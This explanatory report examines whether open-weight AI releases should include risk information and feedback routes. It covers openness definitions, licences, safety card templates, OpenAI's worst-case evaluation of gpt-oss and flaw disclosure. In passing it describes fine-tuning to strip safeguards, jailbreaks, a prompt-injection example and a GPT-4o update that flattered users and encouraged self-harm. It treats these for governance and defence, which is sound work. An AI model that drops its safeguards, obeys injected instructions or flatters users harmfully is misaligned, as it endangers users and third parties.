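# Publishing Risk Information and Feedback Routes with Open AI Models

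## What an open model release contains and what open source asks for

An AI model like those used in chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software adjusts billions of these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others post them online, where anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

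Developers of open-weight models took much of their vocabulary, and many of their licences, from open-source software, where programmers publish code for anyone to use, study, change and share. People now disagree about whether open-source practices are enough for AI, or whether developers who release a model should also publish risk information and maintain a feedback route. Risk information means specific, checkable statements about how the model can cause harm, how the developer tested for it and what remains unknown. A feedback route is a published way to report a problem to someone who has committed to reading the report and responding. The main documents that define openness in AI don't require either for a model to be called open.

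### What a release can contain

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a developer could publish. The code includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the programs that prepared the data and trained the model, and the inference code that runs the finished model. The data includes the training set and the weights. The rest is documentation, such as a technical report, evaluation results, a data card for the training set, and a model card, which describes the model's uses, performance and limits.

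An open-weight release usually contains much less than this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the minimum as the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. White and colleagues found in 2024 that most developers released only the architecture and final weights of their models, and that the reports and model cards for many releases gave little detail about training data.

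More recent figures support this. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents of 41 releases against 24 indicators of how fully a developer describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Of the 27 open-weight releases, none gave access to training code or described the mix of subject domains in the data. Twenty-three stated how much data the developer used, and five explained how the developer acquired it. Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24, against 16.07 for the 14 releases with open code and data. Part of that gap results from the method, because Islam and Zaman sorted the releases partly by whether code and data were available. The indicators also leave out deployment and governance, so a low score means that the developer said little about how it built the model, and does not show whether anyone tested the model for danger.

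A few developers publish nearly everything. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team behind Apertus, a Swiss model family, released weights and training and evaluation code under the Apache 2.0 licence and identified every training dataset, all of which are public. The report also documents the models' known limitations and discusses the risks of releasing them openly, although no definition of open source required the team to do either.

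### The four freedoms and the Open Source AI Definition

In the 1950s, developers wrote software together and users could read its source code, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) recount in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*. The free software movement arose in the 1980s in response to companies that withheld their code. Later, people who wanted the same practices without the movement's political tone introduced the term "open source". Both groups endorse four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the definition of open-source software and approves licences that meet it.

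Weights alone provide some of these freedoms more fully than others. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James explains that a person with the weights can run a model locally and train it further on new data (fine-tuning). However, they can modify the model only within limits, and cannot fully study it without the training code and a description of the data.

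The Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. The preamble gives the purpose: to bring the benefits of open source, among them autonomy, transparency and collaborative improvement, to AI. The central clause then restates the four freedoms for AI systems and attaches a precondition, access to the "preferred form" for making modifications. For machine learning that form has three elements:

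- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale.
- **Code.** The developer must provide the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
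- **Parameters.** The developer must provide the weights, on terms that the Initiative approves.

Under the remaining clauses, a licensor may require modified versions to carry the same terms, and anyone who calls a model or a set of weights "open source" must supply the data information and code behind it. The Initiative leaves open which legal instrument should make the weights free, and ends with definitions of "AI system" and "machine learning".

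The Definition does not require a developer to test a model for harm, report the results, or name a person who receives reports. The data clause comes closest to covering risk information, because knowing that a developer filtered certain material out of the training set tells a reader something about what the model may be unable to do. But the clause exists so that others can rebuild the system, and a developer could satisfy it without disclosing any known dangers. The code clause covers code for validation and testing, but not the results. The Open Source Initiative's checklist accompanying the Definition lists both evaluation results and the model card as optional.

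The omission is deliberate. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, does not prevent developers from practising it, and leaves the subject to "a separate conversation". The Definition's text supports the second point, because the four freedoms rule out restrictions on users, and publishing a list of known hazards does not restrict anyone.

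Elsewhere on the same page, the Initiative treats how to fix a buggy AI system as a core question for the Definition. Its answer is a list of materials: the software that built the dataset, the software that trained the system, the resulting parameters, and all training data that the developer can legally share. With these, anyone who finds a fault should be able to fix it in their own copy. The answer does not cover telling the original developer, or other people who run the same model, about the fault.

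Critics of the Definition have objected most strongly to its treatment of training data. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier, 2024) argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that hospitals, for example, cannot lawfully share patient records, and that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The Definition may still change. In November 2026, the Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about its future.

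### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation hosts many large open-source projects. Its AI arm, LF AI & Data, published *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), which groups White and colleagues' 17 components into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level and covers the weights, the architecture and basic documents. Class II adds code for training, inference and evaluation. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets and intermediate versions of the weights. All required components must carry an open licence except the datasets, which may have any licence or none, though the specification recommends an open one. Developers classify their own releases.

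| Item | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Model Openness Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights and architecture | Required | Required in all classes |
| Inference and training code | Required | Required in Classes II and I |
| Training data | Detailed description required | Required in Class I |
| Evaluation results | Optional | Required in all classes; no safety test specified |
| Model card | Optional | Required in all classes; risks and mitigations recommended |
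| Contact for reports | Absent | Email address in a recommended file |

The framework thus comes slightly closer to requiring risk information than the Definition does. A release must include a model card, which "SHOULD" cover risks and mitigations. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Developers must also report benchmark results, but they may choose the benchmarks, and the examples include toxicity and bias alongside efficiency and accuracy. A release could reach the top class with an excellent mathematics score and no test of misuse. The specification's last section puts AI safety, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security and privacy out of scope.

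The specification's only provision for reporting is an email address for the producer or publisher, included in a machine-readable configuration file that lists the parts of a release and their licences. The specification is inconsistent about whether the file is compulsory, with "MUST" in one passage and "SHOULD" in another, though an appendix treats it as recommended. Either way, an address alone is not a feedback route, because the producer does not commit to reading or answering messages sent there. White and colleagues provide for disputes only over models wrongly labelled as open. They list the community's ability to notify producers of biases and harms among the framework's benefits, but the 17 components include no channel for doing so.

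### Licences, disclaimers and custom

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for software, but many developers now attach them to model weights. Both supply the material "as is". The MIT licence disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose, and excludes the authors' liability for damages. Section 7 of Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and leaves the recipient responsible for deciding whether use is appropriate. Section 8 excludes liability for damages unless the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

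These clauses determine who bears a loss. They neither require nor prevent disclosure, so a developer can disclaim every warranty and publish a candid list of defects on the same page. But the disclaimer leaves the recipient with a risk that the developer may understand much better.

Newer model licences follow the same pattern. White and colleagues argue that software licences fit weights badly because weights are data, and the Linux Foundation has since written OpenMDW, a single licence for all the materials in a model release. According to LF AI & Data, its only substantive conditions are that anyone who redistributes the materials keeps the licence text and the original notices. The licence covers any model cards a developer includes but does not require a release to contain any particular component, according to PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*.

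Open source licences and definitions deal only with access to code, but most open source projects have an issue tracker, a public list where users report bugs and maintainers reply. Many larger projects also publish a private address for security reports, so that maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux, and announced it on a public security mailing list. White and colleagues cite the case as an example of how quickly a large community can find and report a flaw.

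Programmers built channels like that mailing list because they needed them, and came to expect them of each other, though neither the MIT nor the Apache licence requires them. A project remains open source even if its maintainer ignores the tracker for years, so some organisations have written the custom down. The Open Source Security Foundation awards a badge to software projects that meet its list of good practices, which include a process for bug reports and published instructions for reporting vulnerabilities. White and colleagues compare their badge for models to this one, but they award it only for components and licences.

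Paris and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a debate on AI that has drawn too heavily on the definition and practice of open-source software, whose benefits, they argue, do not fully transfer to AI. They sorted 98 concepts of openness from across the academic disciplines into three themes: freedom, inclusiveness, and interactivity. Interactivity here means exchange between those inside and those outside whatever is open. The written definition of open source captures the freedoms well, but exchange between users and maintainers has always been a matter of practice, so adopting an open-source licence does not by itself establish it.

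### How weights differ from code

If models behaved like ordinary software, the old customs might simply follow them over in time. Three properties of weights make that less certain.

Nobody can read a file of weights as a programmer reads code and find the line that caused a bad answer. The Open Source Initiative notes that developers can read and study the source code of the Linux kernel, whereas large language models develop their behaviour in ways that are often "unpredictable and inexplicable". Researchers can trace some behaviour to structures inside a network, but people find most faults by running the model and examining its output. A downloader who wants to know whether a model gives usable help with a weapon must therefore repeat tests that the developer may already have run. Open training data solves this problem only in part. Steen-James describes how researchers inserted new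 information into the training data of Olmo, an open-source model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise and forget it. Such work shows, at some expense, how a model learns, but it does not produce a list of the model's faults.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external filters, which screen requests and answers, from the tendency to refuse that is trained into the model itself. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch off the filters, and further training can erase the tendency to refuse, sometimes unintentionally. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making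 synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A programmer can also delete a security check from open-source code, but such a check mostly protects the person who runs the software, who has no reason to delete it. A model's refusals, by contrast, often protect third parties from the person who runs it. Some safeguards are harder to undo than others. Developers who filtered material on biological hazards out of the training data have produced models with markedly less knowledge of them, though Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at such filtering, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is hard to establish how badly a given model could behave after tampering, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the rigorous estimation of worst-case behaviour among the unsolved problems. It also puts open-weight models only several months behind the most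 capable proprietary ones.

Finally, a developer cannot recall released weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ran that model on its own servers, so it was able to go back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would remain in use.

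Neither source code nor model weights can be recalled once published, but software has an established way to distribute fixes. Maintainers publish a patch, and package managers deliver it to users who may never have heard of the flaw. A model's developer can publish corrected weights, but people who have already trained their own versions from the old ones would have to repeat that work. Permanence is also useful to researchers whose experiments depend on a particular model staying available. White and colleagues count the inability to withdraw access among the properties of open models that bring both benefits and risks.

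### Norms, and the 2022 proposal

Neither the definitions nor the licences require disclosure, so an expectation of it would have to come from elsewhere, and it could come from a norm. A norm is an expectation that members of a field enforce through approval and blame, whether or not a law or contract backs it. Even if most developers publish a model card, doing so is a norm only if peers think worse of a developer who does not.

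Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has argued for professional norms of this kind in AI. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'* finds his case compelling because the judgement of peers can be a strong restraint where law is often weak, and because self-policing could give legislators more time. The article also mentions He Jiankui, the scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce genetically altered babies. His example is awkward for the argument because his field's norms did not stop him, and although he lost his job, it was a court that sent him to prison.

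In May 2022 Reich and three colleagues applied the idea to releases of foundation models, large models that others adapt to many tasks, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). Developers at the time followed incompatible policies. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broad release, OpenAI offered the public access only through its own servers, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. The paper gave two reasons why developers should not each decide alone. A single developer that released something powerful and unsafe could harm everybody. Nobody yet knew how severe the risks were, so developers who shared what they learned would spare each other from rediscovering the same harms.

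They divided a release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. Under "how", they argued that release should not be a one-time decision and that developers have a responsibility to maintain what they release. Users should be able to report failures or systematic biases publicly to the developer, "akin to filing software bug reports", which would turn the custom of the issue tracker into an obligation. A developer who updates or withdraws a model should also notify everyone who uses it.

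Liang and colleagues proposed developing the norms through a review board with members from academia, industry and civil society. A developer would announce which models were available for study, researchers would submit short proposals with a plan for managing ethical and security risks, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision, but others in the field could see when it departed from the board's advice. Norms would emerge from a series of concrete cases. Liang and colleagues stated explicitly that they were proposing a way for the community to decide, not prescribing a release policy.

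The board does not transfer easily to open-weight models. Liang and colleagues confined their proposal to research access, and a board can no longer decide who may study a model once its weights are public. Their demand for two-way communication does not depend on the board and still applies to open-weight models, except that a developer who lets anyone download a model has no complete list of users to notify. The developer is especially unlikely to know about users who got their copy from someone else. It can reach all of them only by publishing the information where they would think to look.

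## What counts as risk information

A statement about a model's harms, tests or unknowns counts as risk information if it is specific and checkable. It is specific if it names a behaviour and the conditions under which the behaviour appears, and checkable if someone with the weights and the same test could show it to be wrong.

The definition should include unknowns because safety tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes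 develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic does not publish that model's weights, but a similar admission from a developer of open models would count as risk information even if no test had found harm, because readers would learn what the tests had left uncertain.

### Six kinds of risk information

The most ordinary kind of risk information is a record of a model's limits and failure rates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives many such figures for two open-weight models. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, the larger model gave wrong answers 78% of the time when it could not browse the web. In another test, users tried to make the model break its operator's standing instructions. It followed the instructions 78% of the time, against 92% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. People building products can respond to the first result by connecting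 the model to a search tool, and to the second by adding a separate filter.

A developer can also measure dangerous capabilities, meaning a model's ability to help someone cause severe harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. With its safeguards intact, gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also tested the model with known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and it avoided unsafe output about 98 to 99% of the time. Results like these can help a school or company that offers the unaltered model to the public from its own servers decide how much monitoring to add.

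A worst-case evaluation measures the same capabilities after someone has removed the model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it a necessary step before an open-weight release, because ordinary tests establish only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour. Their framework is joint work by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. They also want developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between the model with and without its safeguards, and they cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. Users do not need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, since a professional team can do it once and republish the model. The developer needs worst-case results to decide whether to release, and hosts need them to decide how to treat copies without safeguards.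 Specialists in biosecurity and network defence can use them to decide what to prepare for.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had emerged by then that people should assess the risks of openness in this way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had designed a framework for doing so, with six steps that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

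1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found existing research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. Estimates of marginal risk help developers decide whether to release a model and legislators decide whether to intervene. They are of little use to a company choosing a model for its customers, because a model that adds no marginal risk can still give those customers bad advice.

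A model's origin counts as risk information because faults and safety behavior pass from one model to another. Origin includes the parent model, any synthetic data (training material that another model generated) and the source of the safety training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hidden heritage problem" in which developers shape their models with the output or feedback of other models and rarely disclose it in a standard way. People building a derivative need to know the model's origin to decide what to test again, and people running derivatives need it to find out whether a flaw discovered in a widely used parent affects them.

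A developer's reasons for a release show how it weighed the other evidence. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may release a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or to restricted groups, and should hold back a red one. They give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Governments and outside evaluators can use such an account to decide whether to challenge a release, and other developers can compare it with their own plans.

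### From model cards to system cards

Developers now publish much of this information in model cards, which began as far shorter documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a record with nine sections, covering the model, its intended uses, the groups and conditions that may affect its performance, the performance metrics, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and warnings and advice. They intended the card to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). They also wanted developers to report performance separately for different demographic groups. The proposal included two finished cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic language, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*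 (2022). Each of those models did a single job, and an obvious danger was that it would do the job worse for some people than for others.

Risk had a modest place in this design. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists "risks and harms" as one of five subheadings under ethical considerations, alongside data, human life, mitigations and use cases. The original template also had a line for where to send questions or comments, but none for a commitment to reply.

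Model cards have grown longer to cover general-purpose language models, which have no single intended use. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss is more than 30 pages long, and well over half of those pages concern safety.

Some developers now publish system cards instead. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. The rationale is that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, so a system card can also cover the filters and monitoring around a model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build the systems that run the models. Downloaders don't receive the protections built into OpenAI's own products, so the card has to state which safeguards are in the weights and which the downloader must add.

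Models that write out their reasoning before answering need further disclosures. Tse and colleagues recommend that model cards state whether this reasoning is enabled, whether safety monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. OpenAI discloses that it put no direct pressure on the reasoning of the gpt-oss models during training, because such pressure can teach models to hide misbehaviour. The reasoning may therefore contain language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, and OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

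### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues, who surveyed model cards on Hugging Face, propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. They put a model's origin ahead of its capabilities, and observed behaviour ahead of statements of principle. The template has nine sections, numbered from 0.

| Section | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope and purpose | What the card covers and leaves out; it is neither a guarantee of safety nor a use policy |
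| 1. Identity and deployment | Name, version and type; access to tools; parameter count and training compute; intended and discouraged uses; assumptions, such as that users will fine-tune the model |
| 2. Heritage and upstream influence | Parent model and checkpoint; further pretraining, merging or changes of architecture; models that supplied synthetic data, answers to imitate or feedback, and their share of the data; filtering; data sources and copyright |
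| 3. Alignment and safety tuning | Each training stage and whether people or AI gave the feedback; which AI model gave it and how far people checked it; who did the red-teaming, when and how |
| 4. Observed safety behaviour | Tests repeated after changes; responses to direct, reworded, role-play and multi-turn harmful requests; medical, legal, financial, self-harm and child-safety behaviour; jailbreaks; bias; how easily users can bypass the safeguards |
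| 5. Quantitative evidence (optional) | Benchmarks, results, evaluator, date and whether others can reproduce the test |
| 6. Limitations and gaps | Specific failure modes; what the developer did not test; known unknowns |
| 7. Notice for derivatives | A warning that the card covers this release only; advice on re-testing and on updating the card |
| 8. Related documents | Use policy, licence, technical report and data card, and whether they agree; card version and review date; contact for safety concerns and disclosure process |

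Sections 2 and 3 would largely solve the heritage problem if developers filled them in honestly. Section 4 encourages developers to report concrete findings. Its sample entry for direct harmful requests is a refusal rate of 95%. The developer also records the test set's size, the date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers.

The template has gaps, however. In section 4 the developer reports how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, but no field covers what the model can then do in biology or cybersecurity. The template also has no field for marginal risk or the reasons for the release. Many entries are tick boxes, so a developer who tried five role-play jailbreaks could tick the same box as one who tried five thousand. The details that would distinguish them are required only "if conducted". Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to present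 their own models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed a risk the template omits, which is how dangerous the model could become if an attacker altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would alter the model before using it. They considered an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI produced internal versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused and had extra training in biology or cybersecurity.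 It described the method only in outline and did not release the altered models.

The study compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High capability, so a model that scored lower than o3 was probably below High too. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful additional help in creating known biological threats. The main biology results were as follows.

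| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; below o3; level with the three open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% (experts' consensus answers) | Below the experts; one point above o3; comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
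| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3; significantly above the open models |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model completed any scenario without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on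 promising approaches, rather than a lack of cybersecurity skill. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible in a private test environment but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to High capability and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On the first question, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised the model to that level. On the second, OpenAI concluded that a significant advance was unlikely, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to" the release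 decision, which also depended on other considerations.

The assessment of marginal risk depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this reasoning relies on a changing baseline and OpenAI's internal framework, with no external oversight.

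SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method from outside OpenAI. They made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The objection about oversight therefore applies to the release decision but not to the experiments.

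Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model scores two points above the best existing one, no single release looks significant, but ten releases raise the best score by twenty points. Developers therefore also need to report absolute capability.

The measurements could understate or overstate the risk. OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did. It did not alter the rival open models, so they could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest. This strengthens the finding of low marginal risk, because an unaltered rival that matches an altered gpt-oss would presumably do at least as well after similar training. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and doing well on them does not prove that a model could help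 carry out an attack.

In the study, the released model scored about zero on the long-form biology questions because it always refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' 20%. A downloader would not learn this from a standard model card. A reader who saw only the released model's score could mistake its refusals for inability.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half before training, but gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. A company that lets customers fine-tune gpt-oss should therefore not rely on the model's refusals or on gaps in its knowledge, and needs to screen customers or outputs itself. This information matters little to someone who uses the unaltered model to summarise meetings.

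Stronger open models have since appeared. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and that Kimi K2.5 led in agentic search at its release in January 2026. The worst-case scores still apply to gpt-oss, although better techniques might now extract more capability from the same weights. The comparison with other open models applies only to the summer of 2025, so a developer releasing a model today would have to repeat it.

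### Hard cases

Many model cards contain a sentence such as "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues call this a non-operational claim because it specifies no test, no observed failure and no conditions under which safety fails. The sentence is true of almost every language model and no experiment could refute it, so it is not risk information. A statement can be risk information without including a number. OpenAI's warning about unfiltered reasoning gives no failure rate, but it identifies where the problem occurs and what a developer should do, and anyone with the weights can check it.

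A benchmark score may be of little use without its test conditions. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on requests for help with non-violent illicit acts using two sets of conversations. The model scored 1.000 on the older set and 0.692 on a harder one with longer exchanges. A model card could report either figure under the same heading. *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark of brain-imaging analysis, tested 19 models with and without the analysis protocol in their instructions. Every model did worse without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by an average of 0.09 for closed models and 0.38 for open-weight models. A score becomes risk information when the developer adds the model version, the test set, the instructions and tools, the number of attempts, the grading method and whether the safeguards were in place.

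Sometimes a developer says it ran a test but withholds the result. A downloader then learns only that the developer ran the test, which is no basis for a decision. A government or auditor may gain slightly more, because it knows what to ask for. The gpt-oss study has a milder version of this problem. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described a holistic process, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Readers can examine the test results but cannot check OpenAI's verdict against the thresholds, so the scores count fully as risk information and the verdict only in part. A developer with good reason to keep a threshold secret could at least have a named outsider confirm that the model fell below it.

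Risks found after release also count, because the definition isn't limited to what the developer knew at release. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training, architecture, tools or mode of release changes materially, and they allow for a released model to move into the red zone. If that happens, people running copies have to decide whether to stop, add a filter or switch models, and a card that nobody has updated since release will not help them decide.

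Some later risks arise in derivative models. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains gpt-oss and publishes the new weights. The threat model in OpenAI's study does not cover this case. The original developer could publish a warning about such a model only after learning of it, most likely from someone outside the company.

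## What counts as a feedback route

A person who finds a fault in a model can help its other users only if the finding reaches someone who can act on it. This takes more than a published address. A complete feedback route has eight steps.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Address | The developer publishes where to send reports, in a place where users will look |
| Scope | The developer states which kinds of problem it accepts |
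| Intake | The reporter supplies the model version, settings, prompts and outputs, and the recipient records them |
| Triage | The recipient tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and decides who should deal with it |
| Reply | The recipient tells the reporter what it decided and why |
| Change | The developer corrects the model, the software around it or the documentation |
| Notice | The recipient warns others affected, such as hosts and developers of related models |
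| Publication | The developer or a public database records the problem where anyone can find it |

A developer has a feedback route if it reliably carries out the steps from providing a contact address to replying to reports. Whether it should also make a change, issue a notice or publish something depends on the report, since a mistaken complaint calls for none of these. But if even valid reports never lead to any such action, users have little reason to send them.

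Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI, from model providers to application makers. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 mentioned AI-related problems in their policies. Policies that discussed such problems accepted reports of technical attacks far more often than reports of bad answers. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, was in scope 71% of the time, and model extraction, in which someone copies a model by studying its answers, 90% of the time. Harmful output was in scope 45% of the time, jailbreaks 27%, and hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts, 17%.

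These priorities suit open-weight models poorly. Nobody needs to extract a model whose weights are public, but harmful output is one of the main concerns about these models. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents, most of which concerned harmful or false content, while the companies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

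To state a scope, a developer needs terms for different kinds of problem, but security and safety specialists use different terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or unwanted effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker, and it may not have harmed anyone yet. The definition builds partly on 2025 work by Longpre and others on third-party flaw disclosure, in which the people reporting flaws neither work for the developer nor test its models under contract. An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

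Longpre and colleagues define both vulnerabilities and hazards as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security professionals use the term "vulnerability" and safety engineers use "hazard". *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, gives the terms different meanings. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope. A hazard can cause harm without an attacker.

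Suppose a law firm uses a model that sometimes invents court cases. This flaw is a hazard because it can mislead an honest user. If a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, that is an incident. If the model also reads the firm's email, and a stranger can make it forward client files by hiding instructions in a message, the firm has a vulnerability, even if no one has exploited it.

The distinction affects who should handle a report. Security engineers can use established methods to assess a leak of client files. Judging a hazard may require a lawyer, a doctor or someone who knows the culture in which an answer is offensive, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that the judgement can change with social expectations. They also acknowledge that reporters often cannot tell security problems from hazards, since a prompt injection may both breach security and produce toxic text.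 It therefore makes sense for the recipient to sort the reports. A developer that has separate addresses for security and safety, and rejects reports sent to the wrong one, will lose valid reports.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software developers have spent about 30 years working out how to handle vulnerability reports. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker first and gives it enough time to reproduce the fault and release a patch before either of them publishes the details. Users can then install the patch before most attackers know what to attack. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adds that following the process protects finders by demonstrating their good faith and helping them avoid legal conflict.

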